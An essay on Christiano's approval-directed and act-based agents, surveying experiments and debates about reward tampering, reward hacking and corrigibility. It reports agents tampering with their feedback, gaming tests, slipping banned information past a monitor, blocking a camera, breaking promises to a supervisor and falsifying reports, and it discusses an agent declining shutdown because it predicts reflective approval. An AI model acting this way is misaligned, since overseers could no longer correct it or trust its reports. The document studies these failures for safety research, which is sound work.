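A critic of Turner's argument replied that every planner has this problem. An agent that wants diamonds still chooses plans by predicting how many diamonds they will yield, and some plans will fool it. On this view, a grader that thinks about a plan at length and marks down plans that would later trick it might do well enough. Turner answered that an agent trained to get high grades will have learned a lot about the grader and will tend to think of plans such as studying how the grader works, whereas an agent trained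 on diamonds will have learned about diamonds. The critic accepted much of this but thought Turner needed to explain how the right training would come about.

Neither of them settled whether an approval-directed agent would manipulate its overseer, Hugh. The answer seems to depend on whether Hugh can stay smarter than the process that generates the agent's options, which is also the ideal given in a reply to a reader of the 2018 reissue. He must also learn what the agent knows, which Christiano later called informed oversight.

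### Rating a different action from the one taken

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned Christiano's distinction into a training method and tested it. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the query. Training uses only that rating. If the action taken has interfered with the ratings, the distortion affects the rating of whichever query was drawn with it, so training does not specifically reinforce the interference.

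"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" (2020) proves that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its ratings if they are for a separately drawn action, called the query, and tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Write the rating the agent receives for query *k* as δ(*k*) + *c*, where δ(*k*) is the honest rating and *c* is the distortion. Because *c* depends on the action taken and not on the query, its effect on training cancels out on average, and the agent learns from δ alone. An ordinary RL agent gets ratings of the action it took, so *c* is higher for actions that tamper, and the agent learns to maximise δ + *c*.

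Christiano's X and Y fit this condition, since X adds 0.2 to everything. NULL and HACK don't, because the hack takes 0.8 off one rating and adds 0.9 to the other. In that case decoupled training behaves like Arthur, except that *p* is now how often the agent currently hacks. A new agent that tries both options equally often has *p* at 50%, slightly above the 47% threshold, so training would push it towards hacking. Training would push an agent that started at 40% away from hacking. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that many realistic kinds of tampering fall outside their assumption.

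In the experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between pairs of blocks in that world encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its own feedback by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw was ever more than 10 away from the true value. They replaced the human overseer with a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

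| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard ways of doing reinforcement learning. The last row shows how often the blocks get disturbed by accident.

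Most of the improvement came from making the agents short-sighted. Agents that maximised approval of their latest action tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek the blocks out. Christiano had expected a one-step AIXI to behave this way. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. Punishing tampering directly worked less well, because a standard agent given a penalty based on a detector learned to get past the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

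These results are averages over two training runs per agent, and the simulated approver judged every action accurately. The approver ignored tampering, which counts in the method's favour because the agent's restraint did not depend on the approver's ability to detect it.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran the closest modern test of approval-direction at Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, they trained language model agents by "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and they cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim. Unlike an ordinary RL agent, a MONA agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later on. The agent can still follow long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

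*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* addresses cases where an agent gets a high score in an undesired way that takes at least two steps. It compares MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback in each.

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests but not for writing thorough ones. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward rose while its score on hidden, high-quality tests stayed low. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve, and they thought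 this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both models avoided the penalty almost completely, but the ordinary RL model still scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

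The third was a small grid world in which a camera watches a hole and ends the game after one box falls in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, but the agent with a horizon of one step didn't. The researchers also added noise to the approval signal and found that even when the signal was poor, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each loan summary based on how well a frozen copy of the model made the decision with it. The hacking came back, and the model learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the frozen copy. They concluded that approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and must not depend on what happens in the world. Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources an overseer might use, and this experiment is evidence against giving it to Hugh,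 at least when the agent can influence what he sees afterwards.

MONA is in one respect closer to the one-step AIXI than to Arthur, because the agent is rated on the action it took. The paper proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to control the current rating, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. So the method leaves Hugh exposed to the misleading descriptions that worried Christiano. It also can't stop hacks that need only one step, such as writing code in the programming task that returns the expected answers. The researchers advise developers to make each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately, and to combine MONA with better oversight.

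MONA's drawback is the cap on ability that Christiano described in 2014. The researchers' example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this cap, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly catch.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers mostly train with ordinary RL, without Christiano's precautions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked how much such training teaches a model to do what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. This is hard to measure because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

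To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies behave differently, each matching the grader's preferences in its own documents, the model is following the grader. Many of the preferences were about trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice was better in itself.

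The method was first checked on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some tests and doubtful on others.

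In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. A late snapshot of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

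Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

Arthur is a reward-seeker by Højmark and colleagues' definition, because he acts on his beliefs about what Hugh will approve of. But Arthur's grader is supposed to be the person he works for, whereas o3's grader was a program. The late snapshots of o3 followed that program even when they believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Approval-direction would face the same problem if, during training, developers replaced Hugh's considered judgement with a score that was easier to obtain.

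The study doesn't measure manipulation of a human, and the researchers can't tell whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The second is the inner goal Christiano worried about in 2014, because a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once the grader loses its power. The researchers also review signs that models consider their graders without writing it down. A monitor reading the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

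## Act-based agents and the argument that they tolerate errors

By the time he wrote *Act-based agents*, Christiano had described two designs besides approval-direction, neither of which relies on ratings. An imitation learner takes the action that the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner infers what the user is trying to do and takes the action that the user would prefer. All three designs serve the user's short-term, instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done now as a step towards something else. Christiano thought this common feature deserved more attention, and he called such agents "act-based". The name was Yudkowsky's, and Christiano planned to use it unless he heard something better.

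### Booking a flight

Suppose Hugh is giving a talk at a conference in Lisbon and asks his AI system to book a flight for Tuesday evening because he thinks the conference starts on Wednesday. It actually starts on Tuesday morning, and the system can read the programme in his inbox.

An imitation learner does what Hugh would tell it to do. He would tell it to book the Tuesday flight, so it books that flight and he misses his talk. It might do better if Hugh usually checks the programme before paying for travel, because it would have learned that habit.

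An approval-directed agent chooses the action Hugh would rate highest after a few hours' thought. In that time he would open the programme and notice his mistake. He would then give a low rating to booking the Tuesday flight and a high rating to sending a message that asks whether he has the dates right, so the agent sends the message. If the agent predicted only Hugh's immediate reaction, it would book the Tuesday flight.

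A narrow value learner infers that Hugh wants to be in Lisbon when the conference opens, so it suggests flying on Monday. Christiano was happy for such a learner to correct errors that the user would recognise as errors, but he did not want it to pursue very different short-term goals on the grounds that they would better serve the user's deeper values. A narrow learner therefore doesn't conclude that Hugh would be happier if he gave up conferences and stayed at home with his children. An "ambitious" value learner, which tries to work out everything Hugh ultimately cares about, might reach that conclusion.

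How much the three agents differ depends on how much thinking each attributes to Hugh. If the imitation learner predicts what he would say after going through his inbox for an afternoon, it books Monday as well.

They all treat Hugh's request as evidence about what he wants, not as a goal. One defender of the approach explained this on Arbital with the instruction "paint all the cars pink". A system that took those words as its goal would go on to paint the neighbours' cars and then those in the next town. An act-based system takes the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user wants pink cars but would also weigh side effects when judging each step, so the system has to learn those considerations too. Similarly, Hugh's request for a Tuesday flight is good evidence about what he wants, but the programme in his inbox is better.

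### What "narrow" means

Christiano explained the idea with chess. Someone choosing a move can have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), about its consequences (he doesn't want to lose the bishop) or about the outcome of the game (he wants to win). Beyond the game, he may want people to respect his research team, perhaps because he wants a fulfilling life. At a smaller scale than the move, he has preferences about the steps of thinking that produce it, such as which line to examine next.

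An AI system that is wrong about a low-level preference can do only limited damage. If it wrongly thinks Hugh would do anything to save the bishop, he loses a chess game. If it is wrong about what would make his life fulfilling, it may decide that he should give up chess, and act on that for years. But the low-level preferences come from the higher-level ones. Hugh wants to castle, for example, because he wants to win. A narrow agent therefore still depends on his broader aims, but it leaves him to work out what they require.

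Christiano couldn't say at what level an agent stops being act-based. Many things change between the move and the fulfilling life, and he didn't know which were important, at what level outcomes would tolerate errors, or at what level learning would be feasible. He was sure that act-based agents differed from traditional rational agents, but wrote that "it's not entirely clear what the key difference is".

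He later used a more precise phrase, "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what a person would want to happen in the near future if he had a long time to think about it. One reader illustrated it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The long-term preference corresponds to winning the game, the short-term preference to the move the neural network suggests at once, and the short-term preference on reflection to the move the program chooses after a long search. Similarly, Hugh's stated preference is the Tuesday flight, but on reflection he prefers Monday.

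The new phrase also changed what "act-based" meant. Wei Dai wrote in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) that the term once referred to a simpler kind of AI that tries to do the sort of thing a human would do. Most people later used it for an AI designed to satisfy someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection, which Dai thought was no longer particularly act-based. Christiano also used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably in the original post but later stopped.

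These changes affect the argument for safety. By 2019 Christiano was giving "acquire flexible influence that I can use" as an example of a short-term preference. One critic suspected him of using the term in a really narrow sense to argue that the agents were safe, and in a much broader sense to argue that they could compete with less careful designs. Christiano replied that approval, imitation and narrow value learning were methods for training a component, and that none of them was meant to exceed its overseer. He said the system people eventually used would learn from something smarter than a lone human. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means the safety of the simplest designs doesn't automatically carry over to the ambitious ones.

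### The crater

Christiano's main claim for act-based agents was that they tolerate mistakes in their model of the user. The argument has three premises:

1. Even a rough model of a person rules out killing or deceiving him. Killing Hugh is not something he would approve of, do himself, or find useful for any of his plans, so all three kinds of agent avoid it.
2. A model that is anywhere near right leads the agent to ask the user what to do, and not to manipulate him.
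3. An agent that asks and doesn't manipulate will have its remaining mistakes corrected over time.

He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape in which a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours surrounds the right one. Anything that lands in the crater eventually slides to the same place, whereas the designer of a paperclip maximiser has to hit the right spot the first time.

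The first premise is plausible for acts anyone can recognise as harmful. It is less helpful when the harm is hidden, such as when changing a setting will lock Hugh out of his accounts next year. The agent would have to foresee the lockout and predict that Hugh would foresee it too, or at least want to hear about it.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the vaguest. Christiano gave no measure of how close "near" is. An agent that badly misjudges Hugh's taste in hotels is surely near enough to be corrected. One that thinks he hates interruptions more than mistakes may not be, because it will stop asking him questions. That error is small by most standards, but it affects the behaviour that is supposed to correct all the others. The third premise assumes that Hugh notices errors when he sees them, which becomes harder as the system's work gets more difficult.

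### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought Christiano was too optimistic about the first premise. Christiano summarised the objection in the comments on *Act-based agents*. A system that learns to predict people might form a generalisation such as "the human takes and approves actions that maximise expected utility". To apply it, the system needs some notion of utility and some rules for reasoning about uncertainty and choice, and these would differ slightly from Hugh's. The differences wouldn't show in ordinary cases, but in an extreme case the system might calculate that killing Hugh has the highest utility, and so predict that he would approve.

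Christiano was "not impressed". Predicting that Hugh will approve of his own death is a mistake, and a comical one to a human. The dispute is therefore about whether the error is easy to notice or only seems easy to humans, who are used to predicting one another.

He gave several reasons for thinking it is easy. People have discussed this kind of mistake in advance and said they wouldn't endorse irreversible and possibly catastrophic actions without checking with other people first. The system only has to learn that someone who calls an act a catastrophic mistake probably won't do it. That is simpler than modelling the person as a rational agent, and a rational-agent model would also have to explain what the person says. To make the error, the system would have to be decent at predicting actions but hopeless at predicting how people talk about them, or it would have to imagine Hugh patiently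 explaining why everyone should die and fail to see that real people don't give such explanations.

He also doubted that a learner would ever settle on utility maximisation as its theory of people, because the theory predicts their behaviour so badly. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. A simple utility maximiser hands it over, because the reward is large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Christiano thought that a value system vulnerable to this trick would behave badly all the time, so the learner would have plenty of evidence against it. The learner doesn't need the right answer in a strange case as long as it detects its own uncertainty.

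The best reply to this comes from a related exchange about a system that acts on its predictions of what a person would tell it and only occasionally consults the person. Christiano claimed that if the people and the original design were sound, such a system would fail catastrophically only by making a prediction that seemed obviously and badly wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) asked to whom it would seem wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The human is appalled, since red is nothing like white, but "red" was a reasonable guess from what the AI had seen.

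Christiano's point about uncertainty helps most when the AI has seen few barrels. If it starts with no idea how often the balls are red, then after nine red barrels it should be about 91% (10/11) confident that the next one is red. When a mistake would be disastrous, a 9% chance of one is a good reason to ask Hugh, so an AI that keeps track of its doubts is safe here. After 999 red barrels, the doubt is about one in a thousand. Unless the stakes are enormous, asking then seems a waste of Hugh's time, although the next barrel may still be white.

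Yudkowsky also worried about errors that are individually harmless. Suppose a person would raise some vital point at least once in every hundred rounds of instructions. In any one round, the best prediction is that they won't raise it, so a system that always acts on the likeliest prediction could go through all hundred rounds without the point coming up. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that the point becomes almost certain by the hundredth round, so omitting it then would be a large error. But there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million of them. The system could instead sample predictions in proportion to their probability. With a 1% chance per round, the point would come up at least once in a hundred rounds about 63% of the time, which is better but not reassuring if the point is vital.

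Christiano's argument is stronger on the original example. People have written so much about not wanting to die that a learner would need to ignore a great deal of evidence to get it wrong, and today's language models predict such preferences easily. Yudkowsky's barrels still matter for questions on which people have said little, or on which past cases are all misleading. Neither was mainly discussing a further problem, which is that a system can predict what people want and act on something else, as the late o3 snapshots did when they sided with their grader.

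### Carey's objection

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post, accepted that the crater might exist for actions like those people take. If an agent chooses from roughly that range, something close to good behaviour is probably good as well. But an agent that searches all possible actions for the highest score may find one that nobody had thought of, or one that satisfies the letter of the score in some extreme way.

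He mentioned quantilising as an example of the safer sort of design. A quantiliser ranks the actions a person might take and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. If one human action in a million is catastrophic, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's choices will be, even if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because if a catastrophic action gets the highest score, the maximiser picks it every time, however rarely a person would.

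The objection therefore affects the three kinds of act-based agent differently. An imitation learner that reproduces the spread of things Hugh might do stays close to the human range and is fairly safe from it. An approval-directed agent is exposed because it takes the action with the highest expected rating. A narrow value learner is exposed to the extent that it searches hard for the best way to serve the preferences it has inferred. Covering all three with one term is a drawback here, because Christiano made the robustness argument for all of them at once, and it is strongest for the imitation learner, which is least able to outdo its user.

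Christiano discussed something similar in the exchange about predicted instructions. He expected a predicted human to choose instructions that are as good as possible without killing anyone, and he didn't think this made the predictor's task much harder. He also thought a system could learn to recognise most instructions that people would strongly object to. But he acknowledged that something might go wrong if plans were optimised to avoid being recognised, and said that such optimisation should never happen. A plain approval-maximiser comes uncomfortably close to it, since it searches for whatever the predicted Hugh will like, so Carey's point stands against that design. Christiano has to reply that a good agent doesn't search in this way, which is why he wanted the agent's internal decisions to be approval-directed too.

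### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. MIRI researchers treated it as a hard problem because most goals give an agent a reason to stay on. Attempts to fix this usually adjusted the agent's incentives so that it would be indifferent to being shut down.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote that the desired behaviour "seems almost immediate" for an approval-directed agent, which shuts down whenever its overseer would rate that highest. He gave the same answer to a more gruesome case of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything it could reveal about what the user wants. Christiano argued that the user won't approve of this, and could in principle approve on reflection only if convinced that the AI had good grounds for its confidence and that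 the matter was urgent enough. He thought an AI should do something so drastic only under those conditions.

Christiano felt that something was still missing, because an AI ought to be able to recognise that its own reasoning might be flawed and act cautiously as a result. Approval-direction produces the caution without explaining the reasoning behind it, since it leaves that reasoning to the overseer. He thought the question of how an AI could reason this way was somewhat promising but didn't make it a priority.

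Christiano extended the argument to act-based agents in the post *Corrigibility* (2017). These agents turn off because the overseer prefers it, and they need no new evidence or "delicately balanced incentives" to do so. He also answered Omohundro's claim that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals from modification. Overseers have preferences about whether their AI protects its goals, and an act-based agent serves those preferences like any others. Omohundro had treated agents that have preferences about their own goals as an odd exception. Christiano suspected that they would be typical among powerful AI systems, as they are among humans.

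Christiano distinguished an act-based agent from one that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves them. If the second agent's values are slightly wrong, at some point resisting correction serves them better, and the agent and the overseer become adversaries. An act-based agent with a slightly wrong picture of the overseer still knows that the overseer would like the picture to improve. It would also want any successor it builds to share the overseer's preferences, not the agent's distorted version of them. Christiano compared the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

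Christiano conceded that an agent would not recover from some small changes. His argument mostly covers situations like those the agent trained on, and he left aside whether the learned predictor would be reliable elsewhere. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than humans might reconsider the principle of corrigibility once it became more intelligent. Christiano answered that the agent wouldn't be consulting a principle, because corrigibility would shape how it reasoned. He hoped training would produce such an agent but did not demonstrate that it would.

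Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* points to a difficulty that the later definition of "act-based" makes worse. An act-based agent in that sense follows what Hugh would want on reflection, so learning that he currently wants it to be corrigible isn't enough to make it corrigible. Suppose Hugh presses the off button, and the agent predicts that after a month's thought he would prefer it to stay on. If it follows the prediction, it stays on. Hugh presumably gets a better result than obedience would have given him if the prediction is right, but he can no longer correct the mistake if it is wrong. Following his reflective preferences saved his flight in the earlier example, but here it weakens his off switch. Christiano accepted that, for the sake of robustness, people might want to enforce corrigibility even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

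A fixed rule avoids that risk but is less flexible. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. They include deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and ordinary task reward counts only after the safety objectives. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game, a formal model in which a machine decides whether to let a human turn it off. The agent defers because its designers ranked deference first, so its deference doesn't depend on its forecast of what a wiser Hugh would say. But the designers have to write the ranking correctly, and Christiano wanted to avoid having to get such things exactly right.

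Dai also asked whose corrections the agent would accept. A commercial system would serve some mixture of the preferences of the user, the developer and government agencies. If Hugh is a customer, the agent probably won't let him change most things about it.

### Keeping up

All three kinds of act-based agent have only as much foresight as their user. Christiano regarded this as the fundamental drawback they share, and also as part of the reason they are robust. Such agents can act wisely only if the user is wise and roughly an intellectual peer of the system.

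He thought this was less demanding than it sounds. Users can get help from other act-based agents, and they can also delegate the judging to people they trust, as people already trust the engineers at Google. The user needn't be quite as smart as the AI, only "within striking distance". He suggested it would be fine if a person took a few days to make or evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds.

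An AI that makes a decision every three seconds makes 86,400 in three days. If Hugh needs three days to evaluate one decision, he can check about one in 86,400. Christiano's counterfactual scheme calls for human checks at close to that rate, so one person working round the clock could just about keep up with one AI. A thousand AIs would need a thousand such people, or reliable assistants to do most of the work.

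Christiano imagined human ability growing alongside AI ability. In this picture, an action doesn't happen if people can't understand how it helps them. He suspected that this was the most common optimistic view of the long-term future of AI, but thought hardly anyone had seriously considered what it would look like or how to bring it about. He didn't expect it to last. It only had to work until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, by which time all current thinking about AI would be obsolete.

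The plan is most fragile when developers compete. A company that accepts actions nobody understands may get ahead of one that doesn't, and nothing in the design of act-based agents prevents the first company from building another kind of system.

### Whether the category is real

Some researchers doubted that there was a stable kind of agent between a passive tool and a pursuer of goals. Issa Rice collected these doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One is that an act-based agent still maximises approval, so it may turn out to be a goal-directed agent with an unusual goal and the same problems as other goal-directed agents. Another is that the best way to predict Hugh, who pursues goals, may be to build a subsystem that also pursues goals, which could eventually overpower the act-based agent around it.

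Rice also reconstructed Christiano's likely answers. Obviously catastrophic actions would look bad to the overseer, who is supposed to be much smarter than the agent in training. The agent's internal decisions can also be approval-directed, and developers can train specifically against worst cases. An approval-directed agent searches over single actions rather than sequences, so a plan to brainwash Hugh would go ahead only if he would approve of each step.

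Human psychology offers some support for the idea of act-based agents. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes a person who takes pride in being honest because someone he greatly admires values honesty. He would love that person's approval, but he won't fake honesty to get it, because he is appalled when he imagines how the person would see the trick. He judges his plans by the approval he imagines now rather than the approval he expects to receive later. So at least one kind of general intelligence can work this way some of the time. The post offers no method for building an AI that does, and one commenter pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good.

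Rice's last point about Christiano's answers, and the hardest to deal with, is that the protection from searching over single actions depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treated something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single act. Hugh can follow what the agent is doing if an act is moving one file, but if an act is running his company for a year, he has a goal-directed agent for that year.

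## Training a learner on approval

Arthur needs some way to predict what Hugh, his overseer, would think of an act, whether a single act means moving a file or running a company for a year. In 2014, Christiano left this prediction to a machine he did not specify. About a year later, he described a way to train such a machine.

### Three black boxes

*Approval directed agents* considers three machines. The first answers questions in plain English, the second is a "math intuition module" that handles only exact statements, and the third learns from labelled examples. With the first, rewording the question is enough to give Arthur a better judge, such as a panel of engineers with a month to think instead of Hugh with an afternoon. The third is the hardest to work with, because the only way to tell it what "Hugh's approval" means is to show it some of Hugh's ratings, and any set of ratings fits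 more than one rule.

Christiano had even less trust in blind search, in which designers would search through possible agents, measure how intelligently each one behaves and keep the best. He doubted that this would produce an approval-directed agent, partly because data on what people approve of is scarce. The designers would also have no control over what went on inside the winning agent. They should expect it to be goal-directed and to pursue whatever score they had used to measure approval-direction. An agent that earned Hugh's approval in every test might also fail to earn it elsewhere, much as humans invented contraception even though natural selection had favoured those who had more children.

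Christiano pointed out that scarce data and unreliable generalisation would also cause problems for anyone trying to give such an agent a particular goal. But training a neural network is a search of roughly this kind, so his doubts applied to the method that later produced today's AI systems. In *Recent AI safety work*, which described the proposal to LessWrong readers, he called it "highly improbable" that deep learning architectures could reach human-level performance. He still wanted to know whether they could be made safe if they did, and thought there was a good chance of finding a plausibly safe design for some of them.

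### Why he came to prefer learning

By November 2015, when he published *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano preferred to define approval through supervised learning. This was partly because of his argument about the two boxes and the diamond, which holds that someone judging an AI system's action needs to know only what the system knows. Real people, helped by AI systems, could therefore do the judging, and their verdicts could serve as training examples. Until then, "what Hugh would say on reflection" had been a hypothetical that somebody had to define. With real verdicts, the user is whoever gives the ratings, and reflection is whatever that person does before giving one. Christiano wrote that this took his schemes from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today".

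Real reflection has to be fairly short, however, and he had in mind exchanges of perhaps a week between people and existing AI systems.

Developers normally train a system, check that it works and then put it to use. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano observed that this procedure defines good behaviour as whatever the overseer would have approved of if the present situation had appeared in training. A strange situation may have been extremely unlikely to appear there. For example, a trading system that meets a stock exchange closed by an earthquake has to guess what its overseer would have said about a case that nobody would have put in the training data. Counterfactual oversight addresses this problem by having the overseer keep rating a small random sample of the system's real decisions while it is in use. The earthquake is then as likely to be sampled as any other moment, and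 the system only has to predict what the overseer would say if it were. Christiano had expected human feedback to be useful only as a source of hints about a goal that the designers defined in some other way. Counterfactual oversight changed his mind, although he thought many related problems remained.

Christiano also had reasons to concentrate on reinforcement learning (RL). In episodic RL, the learner makes a series of separate attempts, called episodes, and receives a reward in each. He argued in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* that any algorithm able to perform well in the real world could probably do well at episodic RL too, so assuming a good RL algorithm was "almost a non-assumption". RL was also an especially hard case for most safety methods, so a method that worked there would probably work for easier kinds of AI.

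In *The state of the steering problem*, an undated progress report, Paul Christiano compared his solutions for different kinds of AI capability. He used "steering problem" to mean the problem of turning a powerful capability into a system that is both efficient and aligned with human interests. For a machine that answers precise questions, he had a reasonable candidate, but it was hard to test and depended on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For RL or supervised learners, he had a "superficially plausible" solution but "little idea whether it would really work". The whole problem seemed much easier than he had expected.

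Sampling real decisions resolves the concern raised in 2014 about agents that behave well only in tests. It helps less with the scarcity of data, and it does not address goals that form inside the learner, which Christiano left for later research.

### A proposer and a challenger

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano replaced Arthur with two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes actions, and B sometimes objects to them. Each time the system has to act, it does the following:

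1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system carries it out and moves on to the next decision.
2. With probability 1%, the proposal goes to B, which answers 0 or 1. If B answers 0, the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B answers 1, it has challenged the proposal, and the system calls the overseer.
4. The overseer investigates. She can start any number of further agents of the same kind to help her. The helpers are more cautious than the original, because every one of their proposals goes to B.
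5. She gives A +1 or −1 according to whether the proposal was good, and B +1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system drops the challenged action and goes back to step 1, where A makes a new proposal.

Suppose the system pays Hugh's bills and A proposes to pay a plumber's invoice. The proposal happens to go to B, which challenges it. Hugh asks one helper to compare the bank details with last year's invoice and another to check the email the invoice came with. The account number is new and the email came from an unfamiliar address, so Hugh gives A −1 and B +1, and the payment isn't made. If everything had matched, he would have given A +1 and B −1, and A would have had to propose the payment again.

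The payoffs discourage B from challenging everything. If B thinks there is a probability *q* that Hugh will consider a challenge appropriate, its expected payoff from challenging is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. Letting the proposal through has a payoff of 0, so B should challenge only when *q* is above one half.

The arrangement also saves Hugh a lot of work. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 100 reach B. Suppose B challenges five of them and Hugh agrees with four of the challenges.

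| What happens to the proposal | Number | Carried out? | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes to B | 9,900 | Yes | None | None |
| B lets it through | 95 | Yes | None | 0 |
| B challenges and Hugh agrees | 4 | No | −1 | +1 |
| B challenges and Hugh disagrees | 1 | No | +1 | −1 |

If each dispute takes Hugh an hour, he works five hours per 10,000 actions. Without B, he would need 100 hours to review all 100 sampled proposals himself.

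The protocol is very unlikely to stop any particular bad action. If 200 of the 10,000 proposals are bad, only about two go to B, and the system carries out the other 198 even if B catches every bad proposal it sees. The protection has to come from training. A learns only from scored proposals and can't tell which ones B will see, so it learns to choose each action as if it would have to defend it to Hugh. This is a sensible way to train a bill-payer, whose early mistakes cost a few hundred pounds, but a poor way to train a system that could do something irreversible on its first day.

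A also gets very few scores. In this example it gets five for every 10,000 actions, so collecting 700 would take 1.4 million actions. Christiano hoped that A could also learn from the unscored attempts, an approach he later called semi-supervised RL.

The helpers add work for Hugh that the table leaves out. All their proposals go to B, and each time B challenges one, Hugh has another dispute to settle, which may need helpers of its own. If settling a dispute takes ten steps by helpers and B challenges one step in twenty, each dispute leads on average to half of another, and the five disputes become ten. With twenty steps per dispute, each one leads on average to one more, and Hugh's expected workload has no limit. So the helpers have to be reliable enough that B rarely challenges them.

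Christiano also needed A and B to understand the situation, so he assumed for the time being that both receive a complete description of it. He also assumed that A's possible actions include writing things down and forgetting parts of the history, which Hugh can rate like any other actions. Christiano thought this part of the proposal was subtle and put off the details.

Christiano set a demanding standard for success. If people can automate a task, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it with not much more resources, in a way its operator is happy with. For example, if developers could train a system that would design a rocket whenever rockets helped it make paperclips, they should be able to get the same rocket from an approval-directed system without unwanted side effects.

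### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano thought the protocol would work only if three hopes held, which he called explicability, efficacy and soundness.

Explicability means that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them. An explanation can take longer than the choice, but it must be good enough to tell a correct action from an incorrect one. Christiano gave the example of a drone, which a network can learn to fly by trial and error. It is much harder to train a network that can also tell an operator why a particular motor command suits a particular gust of wind. The protocol requires this ability, a requirement Christiano called "a tall order", because Hugh's ratings depend on whether the case for an action convinces him.

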